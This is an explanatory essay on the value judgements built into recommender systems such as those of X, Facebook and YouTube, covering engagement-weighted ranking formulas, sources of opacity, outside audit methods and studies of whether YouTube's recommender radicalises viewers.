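# Studying the norms built into secret recommender systems

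## What it means for a recommender to have norms, and how outsiders test for them

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos or products, for a particular user. Recommender systems fill the feeds of Facebook, TikTok and X (formerly Twitter), choose the videos that YouTube suggests and arrange many of the products on Amazon. They usually work without the user entering a search query.

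Every recommender system has norms, or standards for which items are more worth showing, whether or not anyone intended them. A feed that puts the newest post on top favours recency. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) argues that designers have to decide what to promote as well as what to keep out. A rule against false news doesn't determine which true stories should come first, and the software can't order anything without an objective, the quantity its builders want it to maximise. Sorting posts by time doesn't avoid the problem either. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, points out that a chronological feed is also an algorithm, and that it still gives more reach to people who already have a lot of it.

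The companies that run the largest recommender systems disclose only parts of them, so researchers studying the systems' norms mostly work from outside. How much they can learn depends on how a system assembles a feed.

### From candidates to a score

Large platforms build their feeds in broadly similar ways. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) describes four stages on that platform. Candidate sourcing gathers about 1,700 posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from elsewhere. In ranking, machine-learning models score each post based on predictions of how the user would react to it. Filtering removes stale posts, repeats of what the user has already read and anything marked as unsafe, with some checks running before scoring and some after. Mixing combines the remaining posts with advertisements and other modules. Candidate sourcing is there for speed, since scoring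 every available post at every visit would take far too long. It also matters for norms, because a post missed in this rough first selection is never scored.

The predictions are of engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and watch time. A company may care more about whether a user is still around next year, but nobody can measure how showing one post affects that. Platforms can record engagement for every item in the feed, which is why, in Narayanan's account, almost every social media platform ranks mainly by some prediction of it. Engagement is sometimes a poor proxy for the company's larger goals. Facebook, for example, found that sending more notifications raised engagement in the short term but lowered it over a year.

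To turn several predictions into one score, the system adds them up with weights:

score = (w₁ × p₁) + (w₂ × p₂) + … + (wₙ × pₙ)

Each p is the predicted probability that this user will take a certain action on this item, such as liking it or replying to it. Each w is a weight that sets how much that action counts. Models learn the probabilities from past behaviour, while people set the weights. A weight can be negative, so that a likely complaint lowers an item's score. Platforms use different formulas (YouTube ranks mainly by predicted watch time), but the weighted sum is still in use. In X's description of its newer ranking model, which it adapted from its language model Grok, the final score is a weighted combination of predictions.

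Recommenders often adjust the score after computing the sum. Bekavac and Mayer found a chain of multipliers in X's code that do this, for instance to mark down replies and posts from accounts the user does not follow. To outsiders, such a multiplier works as a hidden boost or penalty.

### Why a weight is a normative choice

Take two posts competing for the top of one user's feed, with invented numbers. The system predicts that the user will like post A with probability 0.10 and reply to it with probability 0.01. For post B, the probabilities are 0.04 for a like and 0.05 for a reply. So A is the more likeable post and B the one more likely to start a conversation, or a quarrel. Set the weight of a like at 1 and call the weight of a reply w. Post B comes out on top when

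0.04 + 0.05w > 0.10 + 0.01w

which simplifies to 0.04w > 0.06, or w > 1.5.

| | Like | Reply | Score if w = 1 | Score if w = 1.5 | Score if w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.115 | 0.20 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.115 | 0.54 |

The predictions are the same in every column. Only the worth of a reply changes, and with it the post that the user sees first. (Real weights can sit a long way from the tipping point: Twitter's documentation of 2023 counted a reply 27 times as much as a like.)

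Choosing w is a value judgement, though many engineers would resist calling it one. Narayanan describes two habits of thought behind Facebook's system. One is that the system should be neutral towards all permitted content. The other is that the algorithm knows best, so if people want more of something, the data will reveal it. It's true that nobody at the company needs an opinion on posts A and B, and that the probabilities come from what users did. But no amount of data on likes and replies can settle how many likes a reply should be worth. A team can pick w by experiment, trying several values and keeping the one that brings users back most often. Return visits are then its standard for choosing w, and that standard is also a norm.

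### What the order of a feed gives away

Suppose a researcher sees only that B ranks above A, and wants to know how much weight the system gives replies. Even if the researcher knew all four probabilities, and knew that only the weighted sum affected the order, they could conclude only that w is greater than 1.5, whether it was 1.6 or 160.

More comparisons help. Say that post C has a 0.12 chance of a like and a 0.01 chance of a reply, and post D has 0.04 and 0.03. D beats C only if w is greater than 4, so a feed with C above D puts w between 1.5 and 4. With enough pairs, the researcher could close in on the value. (Even then, only the ratio of the weights would come out. Doubling every weight leaves every order as it was.)

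But outsiders don't have the probabilities. They can see a post's public counts of likes and replies, but those counts cover everyone who has seen the post so far, while the score depends on a prediction for one user. If the model predicts that this user will reply to B with probability 0.08 instead of 0.05, B scores higher, 0.12 to 0.11, even when w is only 1.

A hidden boost has the same effect. Suppose B is about an election, w is 1, and the company multiplies the score of every post about elections by 1.25. B's score rises from 0.09 to 0.1125, which beats A's 0.11. The researcher sees B above A, as before, but the norm behind that order is now a preference for a topic and has nothing to do with replies.

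A researcher can try to distinguish a high reply weight from a boost for election posts. A high reply weight lifts posts that draw replies on any subject, while an election boost lifts election posts whether or not anyone replies. So the researcher looks for election posts that nobody answers and gardening posts that start arguments. If almost every election post draws replies, there are few such cases, and the two explanations are hard to separate. This is the inference problem in outside studies of recommenders, and it is why Bekavac and Mayer say that tests of outputs can show what a system does but not why.

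Knowing the size of a boost is not enough to predict what people will see. When Twitter released code in 2023, readers found that it multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by between two and four. Narayanan warned in *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) that this does not mean two to four times the audience. A higher score moves a post up some feeds, some of the people who then see it react, and their reactions change later predictions. The gain in reach could be smaller than twofold or larger than fourfold, depending on the post and the user.

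### Intention, objective and effect

People who argue about a recommender's norms often mean different things by the word. They may mean what the designers intended, what the objective rewards, or what the system does once users and content have interacted with it.

At Facebook, the recommender's objective differed from the company's stated intention. In 2018, the company introduced a ranking metric called "meaningful social interactions", with the stated goal of showing more from friends and family and less from media and brands. The metric was a weighted sum in which a reshare counted 30 times as much as a like, according to documents that the former employee Frances Haugen leaked. By 2019, the company had realised that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, and content that provoked outrage was gaining reach. In 2020, it cut the reshare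 weight to 1.5 but left the weight for comments high. Narayanan suspects that this change also backfired, since divisive posts reliably attract comments, though he adds that nobody can be sure without more internal documents.

"Facebook favours outrage" is therefore a poor summary of the company's original intention, a plausible guess about the recommender's objective, and a fair description of its effect. Each of these three readings needs its own evidence.

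To study a company's intentions, a researcher needs records of what its staff thought they were doing, such as design documents, internal discussions and interviews. Public statements are easier to get but are weaker evidence, because the company chooses what to announce. *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms* (2021), a survey for regulators by the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain, separates evidence about a company's policies and processes from evidence about outcomes. It treats technical tests as only part of an inspection and recommends that regulators have the power to obtain both kinds of evidence.

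The evidence for a recommender's objective is its formula, with the weights and multipliers actually in use, and some idea of what the models predict. If the company won't supply these, a researcher can look for a formula that reproduces the observed rankings. But several formulas may fit the same rankings, as the example of posts A and B shows.

Researchers can measure a recommender's effect without seeing its formula, but they need another feed or ranking as a baseline, such as the same posts in chronological order. Amplification is how much more exposure the recommender gives a kind of content than the baseline would, so the figure depends on the baseline as much as on the recommender. To attribute a difference to the recommender, researchers need a comparison in which only the recommender changes.

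A recommender can have effects that nobody at the company wanted. In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) describe the "reply girls" who appeared on YouTube in 2012. YouTube let uploaders mark a video as a response to another, to encourage conversation and improve recommendations. Some women discovered that they could earn advertising money by marking videos with their cleavage in the thumbnail as responses to popular topical clips, many of them about news and politics. If the strategy had taken over completely, YouTube would have recommended these videos to people looking for politics. Sandvig and colleagues concede that nobody had measured how far this went, so the case works better as an illustration than as a finding. Reading the designers' plans would not have revealed the effect, because it came from how uploaders used the feature.

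### Three sources of opacity

Outsiders cannot see a recommender's norms partly because operators deliberately keep them secret, a practice with a long history in ranking software. American Airlines' flight reservation system, SABRE, also listed other carriers' flights. Employees noticed that users tended to pick the first flight on the screen, so they chose display criteria that favored American's flights, a craft they called "screen science". In 1984, as Sandvig and colleagues recount, the US Civil Aeronautics Board required the operators of such systems to tell anyone who asked which criteria ordered the flights and how each was weighted. When a ranking uses only a few criteria, this kind of disclosure reveals most of its norms.

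Companies have reasons for secrecy besides avoiding embarrassment. One is that spammers exploit published rules. Reddit made most of its code open but kept its anti-manipulation routine closed for this reason. Companies also usually argue that they need to protect trade secrets. Narayanan doubts that competitors would gain much, because the platforms' engineers already describe their methods to one another at conferences. He says the engineers leave out the details that matter to users and society.

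Recommenders would still be hard to understand if platforms stopped keeping them secret. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine 'thinks'*, distinguishes three sources of opacity: deliberate concealment, a lack of technical training, and machine learning itself at the scale where it is useful. Training helps only with the second. X's public repository has roughly 615,000 lines, and much of what determines a ranking is outside it, in models that learned from users' behaviour. Narayanan argues that the data matter more than the code, because two models with different algorithms and the same training data will generally behave more alike than two with the same algorithm and different data. Platforms can't publish those data, or the models, without exposing their users' private behaviour. Even short, public code can be hard to interpret. When part of Reddit's ranking algorithm was open to all, expert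 programmers disagreed in public about what it did.

The third kind of ignorance concerns behaviour that emerges only in use. Information about it may not exist until somebody runs the system and measures. In a simplified simulation of a social network, Narayanan reduced the chance that users would notice a certain post in their feeds. A 10 per cent reduction barely changed how many people the post reached, but a 20 per cent reduction cut its reach tenfold, because the chain of reshares died out near the start. The figures come from a toy model, and he says they are not important in themselves. But anyone who read "20 per cent" in a configuration file, inside or outside the company, could not have foreseen the result. Disclosure can therefore end secrecy without removing this kind of ignorance.

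### The audit designs

In this field, an audit is a systematic test of a system's behaviour to answer a stated question, usually without the company's help. The term comes from social science more than from accounting. In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed field tests for racial discrimination in housing. In a common later version, researchers answer job advertisements with equally good résumés, some under the name Emily and some under the name Lakisha, and compare the replies. Sandvig and colleagues proposed testing internet platforms similarly and described five designs. Bandy (2021), in *Problematic Machine Behavior*, used a version of their scheme to sort 62 published audits, of which 25 examined search engines and only eight examined recommenders.

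In a **code audit**, researchers read the software. This is the most direct way to learn which signals a system uses and what it is designed to maximise, but it reveals little about the system's results. Sandvig and colleagues remark that no one should expect to find a line instructing the program to discriminate, and that code and data may together cause harm that neither would cause alone. Weights often sit in separate settings that a company can change at any time, and outsiders cannot confirm that the published code is the code that runs. Code audits are also rare. Bandy called the method underexplored in 2021, and Bekavac and Mayer cite a 2025 review of 176 audits, only one of which inspected source code.

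A **scraping audit** uses automated requests to collect data from a platform's web pages or its interface for programmers, without pretending to be an ordinary user. The researcher controls what to request and when, and can gather a lot of data quickly. This works well for rankings that are the same for everyone, but it misses personalisation, which is most of what a recommender does. It also provides little evidence about causes, because the researcher assigns nothing at random. A small change to a page's layout can break the scraping tools.

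A **sock puppet audit** uses automated accounts that imitate users, and is the type of audit most similar to the résumé experiment. The researcher decides what each account follows, watches and clicks, so two accounts can have histories that differ in only one respect. A consistent difference between their feeds then points to that respect as the cause. The design does not include real people, with their years of messy behaviour. In a variant that Bandy calls the carrier puppet, the false accounts also alter what real users experience, for example by placing advertisements.

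A small German case shows how hard it can be to start a sock puppet audit. Followers of a regional television station, Rhein-Neckar Fernsehen, complained that Facebook showed them only its "Blood & Crime" stories, although the station covered everything from the weather to local politics. Krafft, Hauer and Zweig, in *Why do we need to be bots?*, obtained full access to the station's Facebook account but found its statistics too coarse to show which stories reached which followers. Facebook did not answer their request for extended data access. They ruled out looking into real followers' accounts because they could not extract the station's posts without also collecting everything else on a private feed. So they set up 30 accounts by hand that followed only the station, and had software scroll through the feeds daily.

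The feeds differed after one day, and after three days no two accounts had the same selection of posts, even ignoring order. Facebook began to ban the accounts on the fourth day, and none was left by the tenth, so the question about crime stories went unanswered. Because accounts with seemingly identical histories can diverge this fast, a difference between one left-leaning and one right-leaning account means very little until the researcher knows how much two left-leaning accounts would differ from each other. An audit therefore needs many accounts of each type, and the bans make that hard to maintain. Krafft and colleagues would like platforms to admit accredited researchers' bots, but they recognize that a company that knows which accounts belong to the auditors can treat them specially, much as some diesel cars ran cleaner when they detected an emissions test.

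In a **crowdsourced audit**, real people run the tests. Sandvig and colleagues thought this the most promising design, partly for legal reasons, since platforms forbid automated users in their terms but can hardly object to a person paid to search. The researcher can still give instructions, such as asking people in 20 countries to run the same query. Recruiting enough people costs money, and those who agree are rarely typical of a platform's users.

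In an **observational audit**, people use the platform as they always do, and the researcher records what it shows them, nowadays through browser extensions, donated data or public pages. Sandvig and colleagues listed an early form of this as the "noninvasive user audit". They worried that it would rely on surveys, in which people misremember or misreport what they saw, and suggested saved pages and browser plug-ins as a remedy. Such recordings capture real feeds, including the effects of long personal histories, which sock puppets lack. But the researcher can't control those histories, and Stray and colleagues note how difficult it is to separate the effects of a recommender from what users themselves create, watch and share, often on several platforms at once. The crime stories in the German case could have come from Facebook's ranking, from followers who clicked on crime more than they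 realised, or from each reinforcing the other, and a recording of the followers' feeds would look much the same in each case.

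## YouTube: norms read from published papers and business conditions

Outsiders depend mostly on documents to learn why a recommender's builders preferred one goal to another. YouTube has produced a fair number, and its engineers have described parts of the recommender at academic conferences since 2010.

Rieder, Gordon and Sileno (2023), in *Mapping Value(s) in AI*, use YouTube to develop a method for reading such material. They call it encircling, a term they took from researchers who study secret prisons, the arms trade and similar subjects. Those researchers may never see the classified files, so they gather related evidence from as many sources as they can, improvise when one fails, and treat each refusal as information about what the institution considers sensitive. Rieder and colleagues study companies in the same way. They aim to narrow down which norms went into the system and how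 they got there, but don't expect to uncover a hidden agenda.

### Three layers of evidence

The outermost layer is "ambient technical knowledge", the ideas that engineers learn from their field before they work at YouTube. The sources are old papers, textbooks and free software. GroupLens, a 1994 system that recommended online news articles, compared users' ratings and ignored what the articles were about, on the assumption that people who agreed in the past would probably agree again. Many later recommenders used this approach, called collaborative filtering. Rieder and colleagues think it partly explains why these systems handle misinformation and extremism badly.

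One standard handbook also lists 14 properties that a designer might aim for, including accuracy, novelty, diversity, trust and privacy. YouTube's engineers presumably know the list, so researchers can check which properties their papers leave out. Researchers can also use free toolkits such as LensKit to build a small recommender and see how its suggestions change when they change its target.

"Local design conditions", the circumstances in which one company builds one system, come next. The best way to study them would be to spend months among the engineers. The anthropologist Nick Seaver did something similar at a smaller company, where he interviewed about 40 people and found that nobody fully understood how the system worked. YouTube is unlikely to allow such research, but researchers can still use engineers' publications, official statements, court documents, creators' advice to one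 another, and whatever they can learn about the business and the law. For instance, an American law on children's privacy led YouTube to introduce a "made for kids" label, and videos with this label are more likely to appear beside other children's videos.

The innermost layer, "materialized values", is the working product. Researchers study it by examining what the interface lets people do and by collecting recommendations in bulk, as in a scraping audit. In an earlier conference version of this work, Rieder, Gordon and Sileno (2020) call what YouTube recommends "a distributed accomplishment", because uploaders and viewers help to produce it. Researchers therefore can't tell from this layer alone whose norms the output reflects, and need to study the other two as well.

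### The papers of 2010, 2016 and 2019

In a 2010 paper, YouTube's engineers described recommendation as an answer to an "unarticulated want". The system computed its suggestions in advance and kept them varied with simple rules, such as a limit on how many could come from one uploader. Each suggestion came with a reason, for example that the user had marked a related video as a favourite. The engineers also mentioned privacy.

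*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, by Covington and Adams (2016), describes YouTube's system after its move to deep learning. The system used hundreds of signals and chose different videos each time a page loaded. Freshness, a preference for recent uploads, was prominent, and Rieder and colleagues note that helping videos go viral became an explicit objective. The engineers preferred to evaluate the system by watch time rather than click rates, because clicks reward misleading titles and thumbnails. In Rieder and colleagues' reading, concern for diversity, privacy and telling users why they were seeing a video had disappeared.

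Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2019), in *Recommending What Video to Watch Next*, acknowledge that people click on videos they end up disliking, or click on one because it was at the top. A model trained on those clicks learns to repeat the choices of the system that ranked the videos. The engineers therefore estimated how much a video's position contributed to its clicks and removed that part. They also divided the objective into "engagement", which covered clicks and time spent, and "satisfaction", which covered likes, dismissals and ratings. Most other writing on recommenders counts likes as engagement. The system predicted each behaviour separately, then multiplied the predictions into one score, using weights that engineers tuned by hand.

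Rieder and colleagues read this split as an indirect admission that the viewer's good and the company's may differ. That goes a little beyond the text, because Zhao and colleagues contrast recorded behaviour with "true user utility", meaning what the same person really wants, and this contrast doesn't involve the company's interests. Zhao and colleagues' paper does establish that YouTube's staff saw a trade-off between two kinds of goal and decided themselves how to balance them.

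### Treating silence as a finding

Rieder and colleagues count what YouTube leaves out as evidence. They argue that the company's choice to discuss some aspects of its system and not others is a normative act, and that it also affects how users, researchers and regulators approach the system. In 2015, for example, YouTube took down a public page on the main factors behind its suggestions.

This argument fails when tested on the supposed disappearance of diversity. *Practical Diversified Recommendations on YouTube with Determinantal Point Processes* (Wilhelm, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2018), published a year before the 2019 paper, is entirely about diversity. Determinantal point processes are statistical models that favour sets whose members are unlike one another. Wilhelm and colleagues used one to reorder YouTube's recommendations after ranking and found that users' engagement rose in both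 the short and the long term. Zhao and colleagues also considered diversity. They wrote that ranking whole lists instead of single videos could improve it, but decided against this because it would take too much computation.

So diversity had moved to another stage of the system and was covered in another paper. Rieder and colleagues had themselves observed that YouTube's papers were narrowing from the whole system to particular sub-problems. A goal may therefore be missing from a paper only because the engineers wrote about it elsewhere. A researcher who wants to treat a goal's absence as evidence needs a nearly complete set of the company's publications, and three papers are too few.

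The diversity papers also show why YouTube values diversity. Wang, Soldo and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Item Dissimilarities*, spread recommendations across a viewer's likely intentions, such as learning something or trying an unfamiliar creator. After filling the top position, the algorithm assumes that the viewer rejected that video and lowers its estimate of the matching intention. Suppose it estimates a 50 per cent chance that a viewer wants yoga, and a 40 per cent chance that a viewer who wants yoga will enjoy a certain yoga video. Once that video is in first place, the estimate for yoga falls to 37.5 per cent, and the second position is more likely to go to something else. In live tests on YouTube, the method increased the number of daily users and their overall enjoyment. Wang and colleagues worry about echo chambers mainly because they give users a bad long-term experience. Nothing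 in these papers commits YouTube to showing people unfamiliar views even if some of them switch off, as a public broadcaster might want to do for its citizens.

Wang and colleagues also omit the full list of signals, explaining in a footnote that they do so "for business compliance reasons". This is better evidence than an unexplained gap, because readers know what is missing and that the company had a reason to withhold it.

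The omission of privacy and of reasons for individual recommendations is harder to judge, because no later paper comparable to Wilhelm and colleagues' fills either gap here. YouTube says in a blog post on its recommender that it wants its systems to be "publicly understood", but a general account of how recommendations work doesn't explain why a viewer was shown a particular video.

### Advertisers, creators and the interface

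The 2016 paper justified watch time as a defence against clickbait. In a 2012 post to creators, YouTube had also given a commercial motive, noting that the average household watched several hours of television a day and that YouTube had "a lot of growing to do" to become the most important medium in more people's lives. Both motives may have been sincere. But someone who read only the engineering paper would take watch time for a measure of quality, which is the best argument for reading beyond the papers, as encircling requires.

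Fortune (2019) reported that YouTube used its corporate metrics to decide how it paid staff and to guide the design of the recommender, which is one way a business goal can reach the software. The company was then developing a new metric called "quality watch time" and had not settled how it would work.

Advertising brought YouTube about $15 billion in 2019, and a YouTube executive said in 2018 that recommendations drove more than 70 per cent of watch time. Rieder and colleagues infer constant pressure to increase viewing. Advertisers can also create pressure in the opposite direction. They withdrew from YouTube several times in those years amid public outrage. The company became more willing to make editorial decisions, and Rieder and colleagues see this as a direct response.

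The clearest such decision is the 2019 policy on "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking YouTube's rules without doing so. The company's examples included phoney miracle cures and claims that the earth is flat. According to an archived page of January 2022, trained evaluators judge whether a video is misleading, intolerant or potentially harmful, and a model extends their judgements to the whole site. YouTube proactively recommends borderline videos only to the channel's subscribers, so it evidently treats a subscription as a kind of consent. In a leaflet, YouTube says the policy cut American watch time from recommendations to non-subscribers by 70 per cent in 2019. That figure is of little use to outsiders, because YouTube decides which videos count as borderline and a percentage drop doesn't show how much viewing remains.

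Editorial intervention at YouTube is older than Rieder and colleagues suggest when they present the policy as part of a shift towards open intervention in systems whose automation was once a point of pride. In a statement quoted by Social Media Today, YouTube says it began keeping racy and violent videos out of recommendations in 2011 and took steps to demote sensational tabloid content in 2015. Rieder and colleagues mention neither in their account of the 2016 paper. An engineering paper can describe a ranking model accurately and still leave out norms that the company applies elsewhere in the system.

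Creators are another source, because they depend on recommendations for their audience and trade theories about what the system rewards. The researcher Sophie Bishop calls this "algorithmic gossip", and the beauty vloggers she studied perceived a marked preference for beauty content. Rieder and colleagues believe that such talk can expose discrimination that no official document would mention. It is good evidence of what creators believe, which matters because they make videos to suit those beliefs. It is weaker evidence about the software, partly because creators also read the engineering papers and may only be repeating them when their theories agree. Tubefilter (2017), a trade publication on online video, ran a video publisher's guide to the 2016 paper, and the publisher thought the paper revealed how the entire algorithm worked.

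Rieder and colleagues conclude from the interface that YouTube has little interest in letting people steer the recommender. Users could not make their subscriptions page the default instead of the personalised Home page, and the only feedback option they found was a "not interested" button for single videos. YouTube's leaflet lists more options, including choosing topics, removing liked videos and browsing without a history. Most of these let people withhold data or undo past signals. They don't let anyone ask for, say, more variety or less outrage, so the conclusion still holds in a weaker form.

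### A newer ranking system

The engineering papers age quickly. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, describe a system that YouTube launched on the page where people watch videos, and later on the Home page and in Shorts, its feed of short clips. It replaced a formula whose settings came from an automated search, so the hand-tuned weights of the 2019 paper had already gone by then. The new system orders videos by

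score = [p(click) ÷ (p(click) + p(leave))] × (R(click) − R(leave))

Here p(click) is the chance that the user clicks on the video when looking at it, and p(leave) is the chance that they abandon the list at that point. R(click) and R(leave) are the system's estimates of the user's future satisfaction across YouTube after each outcome.

The subtraction embodies the norm that a recommendation should get credit only for what it adds to the user's time on the platform as a whole. Suppose, with invented numbers, that R(leave) is 10, because this user would soon return through search or the Home page. For video A the first factor is 0.75 and R(click) is 12. For video B they are 0.5 and 16. A scores 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 and B scores 0.5 × 6 = 3, so B goes first. Without the subtraction, A would score 9 and B 8, so A would go first. When the engineers removed the subtraction in a live test, the watch page's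 own contribution to the main satisfaction metric rose by 0.2 per cent, but the metric fell by 0.46 per cent overall.

YouTube also has secondary objectives, which Wu and colleagues don't name. Engineers no longer fix the weights on these. They set a minimum for how closely the ranking must track each objective, and the software adjusts the weights to meet it. Staff still make a value judgement when they choose these minimums, with the help of live experiments. Wu and colleagues made the change because the old balance was unstable. Under fixed weights, one revision to the model's architecture shifted a secondary objective by 13.15 per cent, compared with 1.46 per cent under the new method. A technical update could thus change YouTube's priorities without anyone deciding to, so a researcher looking for the designers' reasons would have found none.

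Official statements now match this paper fairly well. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the YouTube director Todd Beaupré said the aim was long-term user value, judged by whether people return and feel that the platform delivered. "No metric on its own is a good indicator of value," he said. On its *Recommendations* page, YouTube mentions satisfaction surveys and says it also considers a channel's reputation and quality. These sources make "YouTube maximises watch time" an outdated summary. They weaken Rieder and colleagues' broader conclusion less. That conclusion is that the recommender serves a few measures of how well it holds people's attention, and returning to YouTube is one of those measures, which also suits advertisers.

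### Reasons without causes

Rieder and colleagues say they can't explain the recommender by listing the variables that cause its behaviour. If radical videos turn up among the suggestions, the company may favour them, or it may have left the ranking alone while divisive videos attracted more engagement. Researchers can't tell which from documents, though later tests with automated accounts address part of the question. Rieder and colleagues conjecture that YouTube's engineers know broadly how the system behaves, and infer that there is intention behind what outsiders observe. But the engineers could know about an effect without wanting it, and elsewhere in the paper Rieder and colleagues suggest that growing specialisation may have left the engineers with less understanding and control of the whole system.

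They argue that this reading would still be necessary with access to the code, because code and trained models don't explain the reasons for design decisions. The history of watch time supports this. A complete copy of YouTube's software from 2012 might have shown that longer viewing raised a video's rank, but it probably wouldn't have contained any mention of the hours that households spent watching television. The documents, by contrast, record that YouTube's staff weighed engagement against satisfaction in 2019, but not how many extra minutes of viewing it took to outweigh one dismissal.

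## YouTube: automated accounts and the question of political radicalisation

In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued in the New York Times that YouTube's recommender promoted increasingly extreme videos because they kept people watching. A year later Kevin Roose, a reporter at the same newspaper, described how one viewer drifted into the far right through YouTube. According to *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026), these two articles did much to spread the idea that the recommender itself radicalises people.

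If YouTube's recommender does steer people towards extreme videos, extremity is one of its norms. We can't tell from YouTube's published objectives, engagement and satisfaction, because extreme videos might score well on either. Researchers therefore tested the recommender's behaviour, and for several years their results conflicted. The main tests are now dated, since they used data from 2019 to early 2023 and YouTube's engineers have since described a new ranking formula.

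### Following links without a history

*Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019) reports what the researchers believed was the first large audit of the claim. They sorted 349 channels into media outlets and three political communities. The "Intellectual Dark Web" was a loose group of academics and podcast hosts who discussed subjects such as race and IQ without necessarily endorsing extreme views. People in the "Alt-lite" entertained white supremacist ideas but rejected the label, while the "Alt-right" openly backed ideas such as a white ethnostate. The researchers used growing consumption of Alt-right videos as a proxy for radicalisation.

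They analysed 72 million comments to see whether people moved between these communities. Of those who had commented a little on Alt-right videos in 2018, 23.3 per cent had started out in earlier years by commenting on Alt-lite channels. The share who had started with media channels never passed 6 per cent. So people did move towards more extreme channels, but their comments don't show why.

To study the recommender, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues collected more than two million recommendations between May and July 2019 and mapped which channels led to which. They then simulated a visitor who starts at one channel and follows five recommendations at random, with frequent recommendations more likely to be chosen. They repeated this 10,000 times for each starting community. At the time, YouTube recommended related channels as well as videos. About one visitor in 25 who started in the Alt-lite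 came across an Alt-right channel through channel recommendations, compared with about one in 2,000 through video recommendations. Even the video figure is probably too high, because more than three quarters of the recommended videos came from channels outside the sample, and the simulated visitor could not leave it.

The map came from recommendations to a visitor with no viewing history. YouTube personalises heavily, so a regular Alt-lite viewer might have received far more or far fewer Alt-right suggestions. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that personalisation "could reveal a completely different picture" and declined to make bold claims about the recommender. *Systematic review: YouTube recommendations and problematic content* (2022) found that most studies in the field had not taken personalisation into account either.

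### Training 100,000 accounts

An auditor can deal with this objection by giving each sock puppet a viewing history before recording the recommendations it receives. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) did this with 100,000 sock puppets in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*.

They first needed a measure of each video's politics. For this they used Twitter, where they looked up who had shared the video and which well-known partisan figures those people followed. If R is the number of right-wing figures followed and L the number of left-wing ones, then

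slant = (R − L) ÷ (R + L)

The researchers scored each video from −1 (left) to +1 (right), based on the political figures its sharers follow. A video whose sharers follow 30 right-wing and 10 left-wing figures scores (30 − 10) ÷ (30 + 10), or +0.5. The researchers divided the scale into five equal bands, from very left to very right. They scored individual videos rather than channels because one channel may carry both left-leaning and right-leaning material.

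The researchers then trained each sock puppet by having it watch 100 random videos from one band, for 30 seconds each. Next, they recorded the account's homepage. Finally, they opened a starting video and let the account follow YouTube's "up next" suggestion 20 times in a row, as autoplay would.

The homepages matched the training closely, and more so on the right:

| Homepage recommendations | Very-left accounts | Very-right accounts |
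|---|---|---|
| First video from the account's own band | 58.0% | 65.5% |
| First video from the account's own side | 77% | 81.7% |
| First video from the opposite side | 16.2% | 8.3% |
| First eight videos from the account's own band | 33.6% | 48.0% |
| First eight videos from the account's own side | 57.2% | 68.7% |

The results for the up-next trails were more mixed. Very-right accounts encountered 37 per cent more very-right videos at the end of the trail than at its start, while the share of very-left videos stayed roughly level for very-left accounts. The very-right videos that very-right accounts encountered became only slightly more extreme, with the average rising from +0.77 to +0.79. Haroon and colleagues consider that shift too small to matter for democracy. But the average covers only videos already in the very-right band, which starts at +0.6, so it could not show a move from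 moderately right-wing to very right-wing videos.

Haroon and colleagues also counted recommendations from 4,150 channels that earlier researchers had listed as politically problematic. Their share of recommendations rose from 1.2 per cent at the first step to 2.5 per cent at the tenth, then fell somewhat. About 36 per cent of the accounts encountered at least one such channel, but a similar figure could arise even if nothing was drawing accounts towards them. If each suggestion had a 2 per cent chance of being problematic, a trail of 20 would contain at least one about a third of the time (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33).

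The label "problematic" is also broad. It includes the Intellectual Dark Web, a community that Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had treated as a possible gateway to extremism. They had placed Joe Rogan's main channel, which had a billion views, in that community. The later count gives a recommendation of Rogan's podcast the same weight as a recommendation of a white nationalist's channel.

The conclusions also changed between drafts. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?*, a 2022 preprint by Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, reported that YouTube directed users to "increasingly radical content". The published article reports no meaningful increase in extremity. Both versions give the same number of accounts and of videos watched, so the difference seems to lie mostly in the analysis. The average slant of very-right videos rose from +0.78 to +0.83 in the preprint, not much more than in the published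 article. The researchers had mainly changed their minds about whether a shift of that size should be called "radical".

### Comparing the recommender with the user

Trained accounts show what the recommender offers to somebody with a given history, but not whether that person would have watched something milder or more extreme without its suggestions. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment designed to compare viewing with and without those suggestions.

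The researchers used the browsing records of 87,988 Americans in a commercial panel, collected between October 2021 and December 2022, to find sequences of 120 YouTube videos that one person had watched in a row. For each sequence, they set up four logged-in bots. All four watched the person's first 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about each bot. The control bot then watched the 60 videos that the person had watched next, while the other three followed YouTube's recommendations: one always chose the top video in the sidebar, one chose a random video from the sidebar, and one chose a random video from the homepage.

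The researchers then subtracted the average partisanship of a recommender-following bot's videos from that of the control bot's videos. In an invented example, the real person's next 60 videos average 0.20 on a scale where higher means further right, and those of the bot that took the top suggestion average 0.12. The gap is 0.08, so this person's own choices were more partisan than the recommender's suggestions. If the recommender were moving people to the right, the gap would be negative.

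Hosseinmardi and colleagues ran this experiment for 125 histories, 93 of them from the far-right group, which made up about 1 per cent of their sample. The gap was positive for all three kinds of bot and largest for the one that used the homepage. It also grew with the number of far-right videos in the first half of the history. The gap was close to zero for people who watched centrist channels. A further experiment with far-left viewers gave similar results.

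Earlier research had found that watching several highly partisan videos in quick succession predicts more partisan viewing afterwards. Bots that followed the recommender after such a burst generally watched less partisan material than the real users did, so the bursts more likely reflected a change in the users' interests than caused the recommender to overreact.

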